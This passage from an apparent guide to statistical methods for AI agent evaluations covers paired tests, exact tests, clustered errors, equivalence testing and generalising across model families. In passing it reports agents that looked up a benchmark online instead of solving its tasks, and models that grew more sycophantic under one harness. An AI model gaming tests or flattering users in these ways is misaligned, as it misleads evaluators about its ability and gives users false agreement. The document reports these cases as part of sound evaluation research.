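Evaluators can't always publish complete trajectories, because these may contain customers' names, medical details or company secrets. Evaluators can give each private value its own placeholder and use it wherever that value appears, so that a reader can still tell when two calls concern the same customer. They can also shift all the dates in a run by the same number of days, which hides the real dates but keeps the intervals, so a reader can still check whether a return was made within the time limit. They should then score the redacted files and confirm that every result stays the same.

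Redaction can also prevent analyses that nobody has planned yet. Masters and colleagues recommend stating which fields are missing and why, and whether the release is complete, redacted or only a summary. Four of their 21 releases contain enough to check the results but not the full trajectories. If the evaluators can't release enough for others to recompute the metrics, someone bound by a confidentiality agreement can do so on the evaluators' premises.

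The version field may not identify the model that ran, even if the evaluators save it correctly. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some providers change the model behind a name without notice. The evaluators could also run the comparison three times, publish the best result, and still provide a complete set of files for it. A dated list of planned runs makes this harder to hide, but it can't rule out an attempt made before the list was written.

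Even a flawed experiment can have records from which every metric can be recomputed. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and published all the logs. When they inspected the logs with the help of a language model, they found a data leak that invalidated one customer-service agent's results, so they excluded that agent. They also found agents that had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. A second person could have recalculated these agents' scores correctly without noticing either problem. Someone could also recompute every metric in a comparison without noticing that one arm had easier scenarios, because the tables would still match the files.

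## Analysing paired results from few scenarios

Suppose all 72 runs in the example are complete and their records have passed the rebuild test. For each scenario, the table shows the policies under which the agent broke the rule. The last column is the sum of d(i) across the three families, where d(i) is the result under B minus the result under A.

| Scenario | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Sum of differences |
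|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | −3 |
| 2 | A | A | neither | −2 |
| 3 | A | A | neither | −2 |
| 4 | A | A | neither | −2 |
| 5 | A | neither | neither | −1 |
| 6 | B | neither | B | +2 |
| 7 | both | both | both | 0 |
| 8 | neither | neither | both | 0 |
| 9 to 12 | neither | neither | neither | 0 |

Policy B looks safer for two of the three families. Family 1 broke the rule in six scenarios under A and two under B, and family 2 broke it in five under A and one under B, so D is −33 percentage points for both. Family 3 broke it in three scenarios under each policy, so its D is 0. With so few scenarios, the evaluators need to know how easily luck could have produced these differences.

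### The paired standard error

The standard error of D describes how much D would typically vary if the evaluators repeated the comparison with new scenarios of the same kinds. It depends on the variance of the difference between two outcomes:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive when the agent tends to break the rule in the same scenarios under both policies. An unpaired analysis leaves this term out. Miller includes it by working directly with the differences:

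paired standard error = √( Σ [d(i) − D]² / [n(n − 1)] ).

Family 2 has four differences of −1 and eight of 0, with a mean of −1/3. The squared deviations add up to 4 × 4/9 + 8 × 1/9 = 2.67. Dividing by 12 × 11 gives 0.0202, and the square root is 0.142, or about 14 percentage points.

| | D | Correlation between A and B | Unpaired standard error | Paired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | −0.333 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
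| Family 2 | −0.333 | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0.142 |
| Family 3 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.185 | 0.123 |

Pairing does not improve precision for family 1. If its results under policies A and B were unrelated, it would break the rule under both in about 6/12 × 2/12 = 1/12 of scenarios, and it did so in one of the 12. In family 3, two of the three violations under each policy occurred in the same scenarios, so an unpaired comparison would need 2.25 times as many scenarios to match the paired precision.

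*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a similar result for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, where an unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Correlations from 12 scenarios are very rough, though, so the table doesn't show that pairing suits one family better than another. Evaluators should decide on the paired analysis in advance and use it for every family.

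### Exact tests

A common 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of D. For family 2 it runs from −61 to −5 points, which excludes zero. The matching p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the policies were equally safe, is 0.019. But the calculation assumes that D follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when only four scenarios show any difference.

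The exact McNemar test avoids this assumption. It uses only the discordant pairs, the scenarios where the agent broke the rule under one policy but not the other. If the policies are equally safe, each discordant pair is like a fair coin toss between "only A" and "only B". The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

- Family 1 has a split of 5 to 1. Six tosses have 64 equally likely outcomes, of which one has six violations under A and six have five. Counting the same splits in B's direction gives 14/64, so p = 0.22.
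- Family 2 has a split of 4 to 0. Two of the 16 outcomes are this uneven, so p = 0.125.
- Family 3 has a split of 1 to 1, so p = 1.

For family 2, the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.019 and the exact test gives 0.125. The gap usually shrinks as the test grows, but it can still matter near a threshold. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, and the approximate p-value was 0.049 while the exact one was 0.054. Those values are too close to justify different conclusions, but a strict cut-off at 0.05 would treat only the first as significant.

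The sign-flip test gives the same exact p-values through a different calculation. If the policies are equivalent, swapping the labels A and B within a scenario changes nothing except the sign of d(i). The evaluators calculate D for every possible pattern of swaps, and the p-value is the share of patterns that give a D at least as far from zero as the observed one. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that tries every pattern when there are up to 12 items, or at most 4,096 patterns. Unlike McNemar's test, the sign-flip test also works when the differences are fractions, as they are after averaging repeated runs.

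### Checking whether the comparison can succeed

With k discordant pairs, the exact p-value cannot be lower than 2/2ᵏ, even if all of them favour the same policy.

| Discordant pairs, all in one direction | Lowest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.016 |

With fewer than six discordant pairs, no two-sided exact test can give a p-value below 0.05. The mid-p variant counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the minimum to five pairs. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the mid-p test for small sets of binary results, in line with earlier statistical research. However, it does not guarantee that the false positive rate stays below 5%.

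Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, used the minimum of six as a check to make before paying for any runs. Sethi studied systems that replace a model's answer when it seems unreliable. Such a system can improve the result only where the original answer was wrong, so the number of original errors limits the number of discordant pairs in the system's favour. The model had answered 60 maths problems and got four wrong. Even correcting all four would have given a p-value of 0.125, so the experiment could not have produced a significant result. Sethi acknowledges not applying the check in time.

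For a policy that is meant to prevent violations, the evaluators can make the same check in three steps:

1. Estimate the violation rate under the existing policy from a pilot.
2. Multiply it by the number of planned scenarios. This is the error budget, the expected number of violations that the new policy could prevent.
3. If the budget is below six, add scenarios or choose harder ones before running the comparison.

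In the running example, family 2 broke the rule five times under A. Even if B had prevented all five violations and caused none, p would have been 0.063. Family 3 broke the rule three times, so its best possible p-value was 0.25. Only family 1, with six violations, could have reached significance, and only if B had prevented every one. (If B causes more violations than it prevents, the budget doesn't limit the test, because B can do that in any scenario where the agent followed the rule under A.)

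A budget of six is a bare minimum. If B prevents a violation in a third of all scenarios and never causes one, 12 scenarios give only an 18% chance of seeing at least six discordant pairs. Raising that chance to 80% takes 23 scenarios. Smaller effects need far more. Sethi calculates that 60 tasks give a 56% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement and an 8% chance of detecting a 5-point one, and that an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point improvement takes 157 tasks. These figures also assume that no task gets worse.

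When changes may go in both directions, Kotawala gives an approximate formula for the number of scenarios that provides an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level:

N = 7.85 × (variance of the paired differences) / δ².

The variance for family 1 is 0.42, so detecting a difference of 33 points would take about 30 scenarios. The target δ should be the smallest difference that would affect a decision. Using the observed D instead is risky, because a D from 12 scenarios may be far from the true difference.

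Kotawala also warns about sample-size formulas and software built for unpaired comparisons. Some return the number needed per group, which users may multiply by one minus the correlation to adjust for pairing. In a worked case, this gave 515 questions with three of the five tools tested, when the correct number was 1,028. The tools worked correctly, but the adjustment leaves out the variance of one of the two arms.

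### Combining the three families

The three families together have 12 discordant pairs, ten where only A led to a violation and two where only B did. Treating these as 12 coin tosses gives p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66)/4,096 = 0.039, so the pooled result is significant even though none of the families was significant alone.

But the 12 pairs come from only six scenarios. In scenario 1, all three families broke the rule under A and followed it under B. This may be because the customer's request happens to match an example in B's text. If so, the pooled test counts one fact about one scenario as three separate pieces of evidence for B.

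The solution is to flip signs by whole scenario, so that the three families' results always move together. The six scenarios with a non-zero sum have differences of −3, −2, −2, −2, −1 and +2, which add up to −8. Flipping their signs gives 64 patterns. If all six had the same sign, the total would be 12 or −12. It stays at least 8 away from zero if at most one scenario has the opposite sign and its sum is no larger than 2. That allows six patterns in each direction:

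- all six scenarios with the same sign (one pattern)
- only the scenario with a sum of 1 reversed (one pattern)
- only one of the four scenarios with a sum of 2 reversed (four patterns)

So p = 12/64 = 0.19. This is much weaker evidence than p = 0.039 because the test treats the scenario, not the individual run, as the independent unit.

The pooled test still has a narrow use. If the two policies gave each family the same chance of a violation in every scenario, the discordant pairs would be independent coin tosses. The p-value of 0.039 is therefore some evidence that the policies differ in at least one of these 12 scenarios. It doesn't show that B is safer on average in scenarios of this kind, which is how most readers would interpret it.

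*MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how people and models revise their beliefs about a story's characters, uses the same approach on a larger scale. Each story has several questions, so the statistical test swaps the human and model scores for all of a story's questions together. It samples 99,999 random swap patterns because there are too many to list. The test assumes that swapping the scores would make no difference if people and models were equally accurate.

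Flipping by scenario treats the three families as fixed. Whether the result extends to other families needs a separate test at the family level.

### Clustered standard errors

Researchers can make the same correction to a standard error. Miller's formula for paired results adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

clustered standard error = (1/N) × √( Σ over clusters [ Σ within cluster (d − D) ]² ).

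Here N is the total number of differences (36 in the example), and each scenario is a cluster of three. The combined D is −22 points. Ignoring the clusters gives a standard error of 9.0 points and a 95% interval from −40 to −5. Accounting for them raises the standard error to 12.6 points and widens the interval to −47 to +3.

The size of the correction varies widely. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error of one model's score was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times. Clusters can also affect conclusions about which models differ. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top-ten ranking on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Four were too small for the test to detect reliably, and treating the 14 subjects as clusters raised this to six.

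Clustered errors are also unreliable with few clusters, because a few clusters give a poor estimate of how much clusters vary. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with 100 maths problems written from templates, resampling whole templates to make 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. With 40 coding tasks from two repositories the figure was 53%, and with one repository it was zero.

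Clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, as it did for repeated runs with shared tool faults. Here m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Qiu found a ρ of about 0.74 for variants of one maths template. If the running example's 12 scenarios were four variants each of three templates and had the same correlation, the design effect would be 3.2, and the 12 scenarios would be equivalent to fewer than four independent ones. Qiu's figure is for the scores of a single model, and the correlation between paired differences may be lower. An exact test would not avoid this problem, since flipping signs by template gives only eight patterns and a lowest possible p-value of 0.25.

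When the test has too few clusters, Qiu estimates ρ from other data, such as a pilot or earlier models' results, and uses that estimate to widen the ordinary interval. On the average scores, this restored coverage to 93–98%. The method works only if the earlier data resemble the new comparison.

Some statisticians prefer to fit a mixed model, which estimates the effects of policies, scenarios and clusters together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend such models partly because they also estimate the difficulty of each item. But mixed models are easy to specify wrongly. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, first fitted one with a term for each subject but none for each question. This lost the benefit of pairing, and the standard error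 of the difference between two language models was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired value. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30, close to the paired value of 1.28. Mandujano Reyes also found that mixed models can estimate the variation between clusters as exactly zero when it isn't. With 12 scenarios, a simple scenario-level test is easier to check.

### Intervals for small sets

An interval is more useful than a p-value alone because it shows which differences are compatible with the results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that evaluators should not base intervals on the normal approximation when they have fewer than a few hundred items. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies that approximation for large samples. On a benchmark with 20 questions, some of these intervals extended above 100% and others had zero width.

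They also simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval for one model's score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. Neither clustered standard errors nor the bootstrap, which resamples the data, fixed the problem. For paired comparisons, only their Bayesian methods gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should in small samples. These methods start with a spread of plausible success rates and update it using the results.

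One objection is that the normal approximation works well when its assumptions hold, and Miller recommends it for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept this but point out that nobody knows in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives take almost no computation. A stronger objection is that the simulations drew the true success rates from the same distribution that the Bayesian method assumed, which gives that method an advantage. When the researchers used other distributions, its coverage was still generally no worse than that of the normal approximation, and often better.

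Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues that small tests need a replacement method, but disagrees about which is best. In simulations with 15 to 100 items, the Bayesian interval for paired binary results contained the true difference at least 89.0% of the time in every setting tested. An older method, the Bonett–Price interval, contained it at least 91.7% of the time and was about 80 times as fast. Their coverage is close enough that either is a reasonable choice. The bootstrap did much worse, with average coverage of 63% at 15 items and 89% at 100. These averages include deliberately extreme cases. On samples from real benchmarks, the bootstrap averaged 83% and 95.5%.

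The Bonett–Price interval is simple enough to calculate by hand. It adds one imaginary discordant pair in each direction and then applies the normal formula. With b scenarios where only A led to a violation and c where only B did, let

p = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and q = (c + 1)/(n + 2).

The 95% interval for D is

(q − p) ± 1.96 × √( [p + q − (p − q)²] / (n + 2) ).

| | Normal approximation | Bonett–Price |
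|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | −70 to +4 points | −65 to +8 points |
| Family 2 | −61 to −5 points | −59 to +2 points |
| Family 3 | −24 to +24 points | −28 to +28 points |

For family 2, the Bonett–Price interval includes zero, consistent with the exact test, but most of it lies below zero. The result is therefore more compatible with B being safer than with B being much worse.

Arawjo's software does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it could not be used for the running example. The limit is a practical choice based loosely on the simulations, and exact tests remain valid below it but have little power. With 12 scenarios, the table of individual results is at least as informative as any statistic, and the report should include it.

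All these methods assume that the outcomes are correct. If a model judge graded the runs, its errors can create a difference between arms, and good agreement with human graders doesn't rule this out. Arawjo found that for ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call excellent. Researchers can correct for the judge's errors by having people grade a random sample, but Arawjo's software needs at least 50 judged items to do this. In a comparison with 72 trajectories, people can grade all of them.

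### When no violation appears

If an agent follows the rule in all 12 scenarios, its violation rate and the usual standard error are both 0. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that the bootstrap also gives an interval from 0 to 0. Neither result means that the agent never breaks the rule.

A better limit comes from working out how high the true rate could be. If the agent breaks the rule with probability p, the chance of no violation in n independent scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper limit:

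p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Scenarios without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

An agent that never breaks a rule in 12 scenarios could still have a true violation rate above 20%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, evaluators need about 300 independent scenarios with no violation.

Sethi uses the same formula for comparisons with no discordant pairs. In one experiment, two methods gave identical outcomes in all 90 pairs of runs. Sethi used n = 26, the number of distinct tasks, because repeats of one task are not independent. With this n, the methods could still differ on up to 10.9% of tasks, and their success rates by up to 10.9 points. Using n = 90 would have given a limit of 3.3%, which is too low.

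### Several comparisons at once

The more comparisons evaluators make, the more likely at least one is to look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair was significant in 19.2% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, cut this to 4.2%.

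Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. In the running example, the three families' p-values of 0.125, 0.22 and 1 become 0.375, 0.44 and 1.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can weaken the evidence for a model ranking. Mandujano Reyes compared six models with similar scores on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before correction and three afterwards. Chandrahas reanalysed published MMLU scores for nine models. After correcting for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because answers to individual questions weren't available. A paired test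 would probably have found more of the gaps significant.

With few scenarios, correcting for multiple tests quickly makes significance hard to reach. With three tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0167, which takes seven discordant pairs in the same direction instead of the six needed for a single test. If the evaluators compare all six arms with each other, they make 15 comparisons and need ten such pairs out of 12 scenarios.

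It therefore helps to choose one main comparison before the runs. In the running example, this could be policy A against policy B across all three families, with signs flipped by scenario. The evaluators can still report the other comparisons, as long as they say how many they made and present them as ideas for further tests. Choosing the main comparison after seeing the table would defeat the purpose, because someone could pick family 2 for having the lowest p-value.

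When there are more than two arms and no obvious main comparison, Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with a single test of whether all the arms are equal. In the simulation, this test gave a false positive 5.2% of the time. If the test is significant, the evaluators then compare the arms in pairs, correcting for multiple comparisons.

### A non-significant difference is not evidence of equality

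The results for Family 3 don't show that the two policies are equally safe for that family, even though D is 0 and the p-value is 1. The 95% interval runs from −28 to +28 points, so the results are compatible with B preventing many violations or causing many.

To show that two arms are similar, evaluators need an equivalence test. They first choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, say 10 points in either direction. They then calculate a 90% interval for D and conclude that the arms are equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside those limits. A 90% interval keeps the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence at 5%, because the test checks each limit separately at the 5% level.

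For family 3, the 90% Bonett–Price interval is about −23 to +23 points, so the test can't show equivalence within 10 points. If the policies really were equally safe and gave different results in one scenario out of six, as they did here, an 80% chance of showing equivalence would require

N = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (1/6) / 0.10² ≈ 143 scenarios.

Halving the limit to 5 points would quadruple this number. Evaluators have to set the limit before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose one just wide enough to contain the interval.

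*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) builds this into a method for checking whether a model's behaviour has changed after further training. The method sets equivalence limits in advance and, when it finds no change, reports how large a change it could have missed. It also compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which should differ only by noise. Two of Kaplan's tests have 30 questions with six paraphrases each, and the analysis counts the questions as 30 independent units rather than counting all 180 paraphrases.

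Kaplan's results also show why a finding of equivalence applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on partly harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the model's behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. An evaluator who tested it only with reasoning on could have reported that the training had done no harm.

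## What a few model families can and cannot show

In the running example, policy B led to fewer violations than policy A in two families and to the same number in the third. These results describe three particular models, and scenario-level tests measure their uncertainty. The claim that B is safer for language models in general is much harder to support, because each family contributes only one observation: −4/12, −4/12 and 0.

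### The family as the unit

The test for the general claim is a t-test on the three family differences:

1. Their mean is −0.22.
2. Their standard deviation is 0.19, so the standard error of the mean is 0.19/√3 = 0.11.
3. Dividing the mean by its standard error gives t = −2.0. With three families there are 2 degrees of freedom, so p = 0.18.
4. With 2 degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, from −0.70 to 0.26.

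On average across families like these, B could therefore lower the violation rate by 70 percentage points or raise it by 26.

Leaving out one family at a time shows that the calculation is fragile. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) also uses this check. Dropping either family 1 or family 2 raises p to 0.50. Dropping family 3 leaves two identical differences, so the standard error is zero and B's advantage looks certain, but only because the two numbers happen to match.

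A sign test, which uses only the direction of each difference, has the same limits as the exact test on discordant pairs. With three families, the two-sided p-value is 0.25 even if every difference favours the same policy. At least six families, all with differences in the same direction, are needed to bring it below 0.05.

Running more scenarios doesn't change these limits. Let T be the variance of the true difference between families, S the variance between scenarios that all families share, and R the remaining variance. With F families and N scenarios,

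variance of the mean D = T/F + S/N + R/(F × N).

An analysis of variance on the running example's 36 differences gives rough estimates of 0.028 for T, 0.172 for S and 0.111 for R. The table shows the standard errors predicted from these estimates for other designs.

| Families | Scenarios | Standard error of the mean D |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 16 points |
| 3 | 120 | 10 points |
| 3 | Unlimited | 10 points |
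| 12 | 12 | 13 points |
| 12 | 120 | 6 points |

With three families, going beyond 120 scenarios gains almost nothing because T/F stays the same, and adding families without adding to the 12 scenarios doesn't help much either. The first row is also larger than the 11 points in the t-test. All three families were tested on the same scenarios, so an unlucky choice of scenarios shifts their differences together, and a test based on the spread between families can't detect that shift. The interval from −0.70 to 0.26 therefore applies only to these 12 scenarios, and an interval for new families and new scenarios would be wider.

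Repeated runs reduce only part of R. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, explains that fresh responses from one model may be independent draws from its outputs but are not like responses from different people. Counting them as separate participants makes the sample look larger than it is.

### Why families are not independent draws

The t-test assumes that the three families are a random sample from a population of families. No list of that population exists, and evaluators usually choose models they can afford and have access to. Researchers also often choose models for variety, but that isn't random sampling either.

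Model families also share influences. *PhyloLM* (2024) describes how new models inherit training data or starting weights from older ones, and it recovers known family trees from the models' outputs alone. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of another company's model, which is called distillation. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often don't disclose the mix of training data, even for models with public weights, so outsiders may be unable to tell how much two families share.

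The overlap shows up in models' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both missed a question, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or architecture, were similar in size, or were more accurate. In one extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

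Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that the number of providers or families is a poor guide to whether models will fail together. They measured shared structure in the responses of 38 models by how well pairs of responses compress as one file. Pairs of models with less shared structure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, though the average correlation was modest (−0.22). Evaluators could use such a measure to avoid choosing three nearly identical models, but they tested it on questions with fixed answers, not on agents.

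However, models are far from identical. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that models with similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the questions. Three families therefore provide more evidence than one, but possibly less than three independent draws would.

#### Several sizes of one family

Testing small, medium and large versions of each model would turn three models into nine without adding a family. If a policy's effects on two models from the same family have a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the nine models provide as much information as 9/2.6, or about 3.5, independent ones. Counting different settings of one model as separate models has the same problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning effort as two of the 54 models in its dataset.

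*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of knowledge in many languages, handles this by giving each model family its own baseline accuracy and its own rate of improvement with size. Without these terms, the confidence intervals would be too narrow. Even these terms may not be enough, because some models in a family are more closely related than others. For example, a Qwen model with extra training for coding is closer to its parent than to other Qwen models. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes the same problem with languages, where a single term per family ignores how closely its members are related.

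Testing several models from the same family shows how much they differ. Mandujano Reyes's comparison includes six models from three families, and three of the six are Mistral models. The highest and lowest scores both came from Mistral models and were 5.3 points apart. One model's score may therefore not represent its family.

### Fixed effects, random effects and priors

A statistical model can treat the three families as fixed effects, in which case the study is only about those families. It can also treat them as random effects, meaning a sample from a larger population, and then the spread between families adds to the uncertainty.

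*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data in which three models grade essay-style requests written by language learners. Treating the models as fixed rather than random effects raised the calculated reliability of the combined grades from 0.93 to 0.98. Kishore considers the higher figure legitimate only for a claim about those three models.

Random effects need an estimate of how much families vary, and three families give a very poor one. In Kishore's data, the estimated variance in how strictly the three models graded was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Fits can also be singular, which typically means the software estimates some variance as exactly zero, as Mandujano Reyes found with clusters. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation, got singular fits when estimating separate effects for each model, so it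 reports a simpler analysis.

A hierarchical Bayesian model avoids the breakdown by adding a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. For the running example, a simple version has three parts:

1. Each family's measured difference is its true difference plus noise with a standard error of about 10 points. This comes from R, since √(0.111/12) = 0.096.
2. The true differences follow a bell curve whose mean is the average effect across families.
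3. The standard deviation of that curve has a half-normal prior, which favours small values. About 95% of its weight lies below twice a chosen scale.

The table compares the results for three choices of scale, with no prior preference about the average effect.

| Analysis | 95% interval for the average effect |
|---|---|
| Fixed effects | −47 to +3 points |
| Random effects (t-test) | −70 to +26 points |
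| Bayesian, scale of 5 points | −36 to −9 points |
| Bayesian, scale of 20 points | −48 to +4 points |
| Bayesian, scale of 50 points | −64 to +20 points |

The fixed-effects interval applies to these three models in new scenarios of the same kinds, while the other intervals apply to new families in the same 12 scenarios. The Bayesian rows differ only in their priors. An evaluator who assumes in advance that families hardly differ would conclude that B is safer, because the analysis then treats family 3's result as mostly noise. Allowing for larger differences would lead to no conclusion, and three families are too few to show which assumption is right.

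Priors are still useful if evaluators state them. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) lists every prior in its analysis, even though its 72 separately trained models give the data much more influence than three families would. Leaving priors out doesn't avoid the choice, because, as *DEPART* (2026), a study of seven models in 54 languages, points out, estimating a separate fixed effect for each model is equivalent to using a flat prior, which makes large differences between models as plausible as small ones. With three families, it is best to report the result under both a narrow and a wide prior, chosen before the runs.

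### A large study of six models

A study can have tens of thousands of observations and still include few families. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models from six companies on 2,617 questions. The questions came from four safety tests, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the refusal of harmless requests. Each model answered every question in four configurations:

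- a direct request to the model
- ReAct, in which the model can reason in steps and use simple tools
- a multi-agent setup, in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results

This produced 62,808 responses. Gringras later excluded 2,696, mostly because an older Gemini model had answered the sycophancy questions in place of the intended model, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

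Across all models and tests, ReAct and the multi-agent setup each lowered the rate of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point limit Gringras had set for equivalence. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The table shows the change under map-reduce for each model, where negative numbers mean fewer safe answers.

| Model | All tests | Sycophancy test only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
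| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 (three tests) | excluded |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | +18.8 |

On the sycophancy test, the same change of harness made Opus much more likely to agree with the user and Llama much less likely. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because with about 500 questions per model, the standard error of each change is at most 4.5 points, and both changes are more than three times that size. As in *SOCpilot*, averaging hides the opposite effects, since the mean change across the five models is about half a point. The results again show that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

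The overall drop was 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −8.1 to −6.4. That interval comes from resampling the questions, so it describes only these six models. Treating each model as one observation gives a mean change of −7.0 points and an interval from −14.6 to +0.6 (p = 0.06). This second calculation is rough because Gemini's average covers only three tests, but its interval is about nine times as wide and would hardly shrink if Gringras added another 60,000 responses from the same models.

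The spread between models is also a rough guide for choosing a prior. The standard deviation of the map-reduce effects is 7 points over all tests and 13 points for sycophancy, so an evaluator would need a good reason to assume one of only a few points for a similar outcome.

#### Why the models might differ

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions that the models wrote under map-reduce. The original questions describe a user's political views, values or opinions, and models that repeated these details more often in their sub-questions tended to become more sycophantic. The rank correlation across five models was 0.9, with a reported p-value of 0.037.

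That p-value relies on a large-sample approximation. With five models there are only 120 possible orderings, and ten of them give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so the exact p-value is 10/120 = 0.083. The explanation is plausible, and Gringras presents it as exploratory, but the sample for testing it is still only five models, despite the thousands of sub-questions.

#### What the reliability interval means

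Gringras also asked whether one combined safety score could rank the models reliably. The generalisability coefficient, G, answers this on a scale from 0 to 1:

G = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance).

The numerator is the variance in lasting differences between models. The error is variation that could change the models' order under other tests or harnesses. A value near 1 means the ranking would probably hold under such a change, and a value near 0 means it probably would not.

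In Gringras's earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, G was 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.752. The post concluded that no combined score from these tests had any reliability and called reporting them separately a mathematical necessity. The revised paper gives a G of 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879, and no longer makes that claim. It keeps the earlier result as a check using the data before exclusions. Two other checks gave 0.37 and 0.58.

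With either interval, the data can't distinguish a useless combined score from a fairly reliable one, which is a good reason not to approve or reject a model based on this score. This uncertainty doesn't show that the true reliability is zero, that the models are equally safe, or that the individual tests are unreliable. It also doesn't concern the size of the map-reduce effect, because G measures how consistently the models rank.

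The interval is only approximate. Gringras computed it by drawing five models with replacement, 10,000 times, from the five with complete data. Only 126 different sets are possible, and a drawn set contains just over three distinct models on average. Drawing more sets would add no information about any other model.

### When a ranking holds in every family

Researchers often support a general claim by reporting that the same policy won in every family they tested. Agreement among three families is less impressive than it sounds. If no policy is really better and every order is equally likely, the chance of agreement depends on how many policies the study compares:

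| Policies | Same winner in all three families | Same full order in all three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 11% | 3% |
| 4 | 6% | 0.2% |

These figures assume no ties and independent results, but results aren't independent when families are tested on the same scenarios, because the choice of scenarios affects them all. With the running example's estimates of S and R, the correlation between two families' differences would be about 0.6 even if neither policy were better for any family. Under a bell-curve approximation, the same policy would then come out ahead in all three families about 56% of the time. Consistent results across families are therefore much more convincing when each family is tested on different scenarios, or at least when a second round of testing uses new ones.

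The upper limit used when no scenario shows a violation also applies when no tested family disagrees. If three independent families agree, up to 63% of all families could still favour the other policy, even if the direction is certain in each family tested. With six families, the limit is 39%.

Evaluators can still report agreement usefully if they give the result for each family, name every model they tested, including any they dropped, and explain how they chose the models. For the running example, an accurate summary would be "Policy B led to four fewer violations than policy A in two of the three models and the same number in the third, over 12 scenarios." Calling this "a consistent advantage across model families" would hide the tie and suggest a broader result.

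### Decisions about one model

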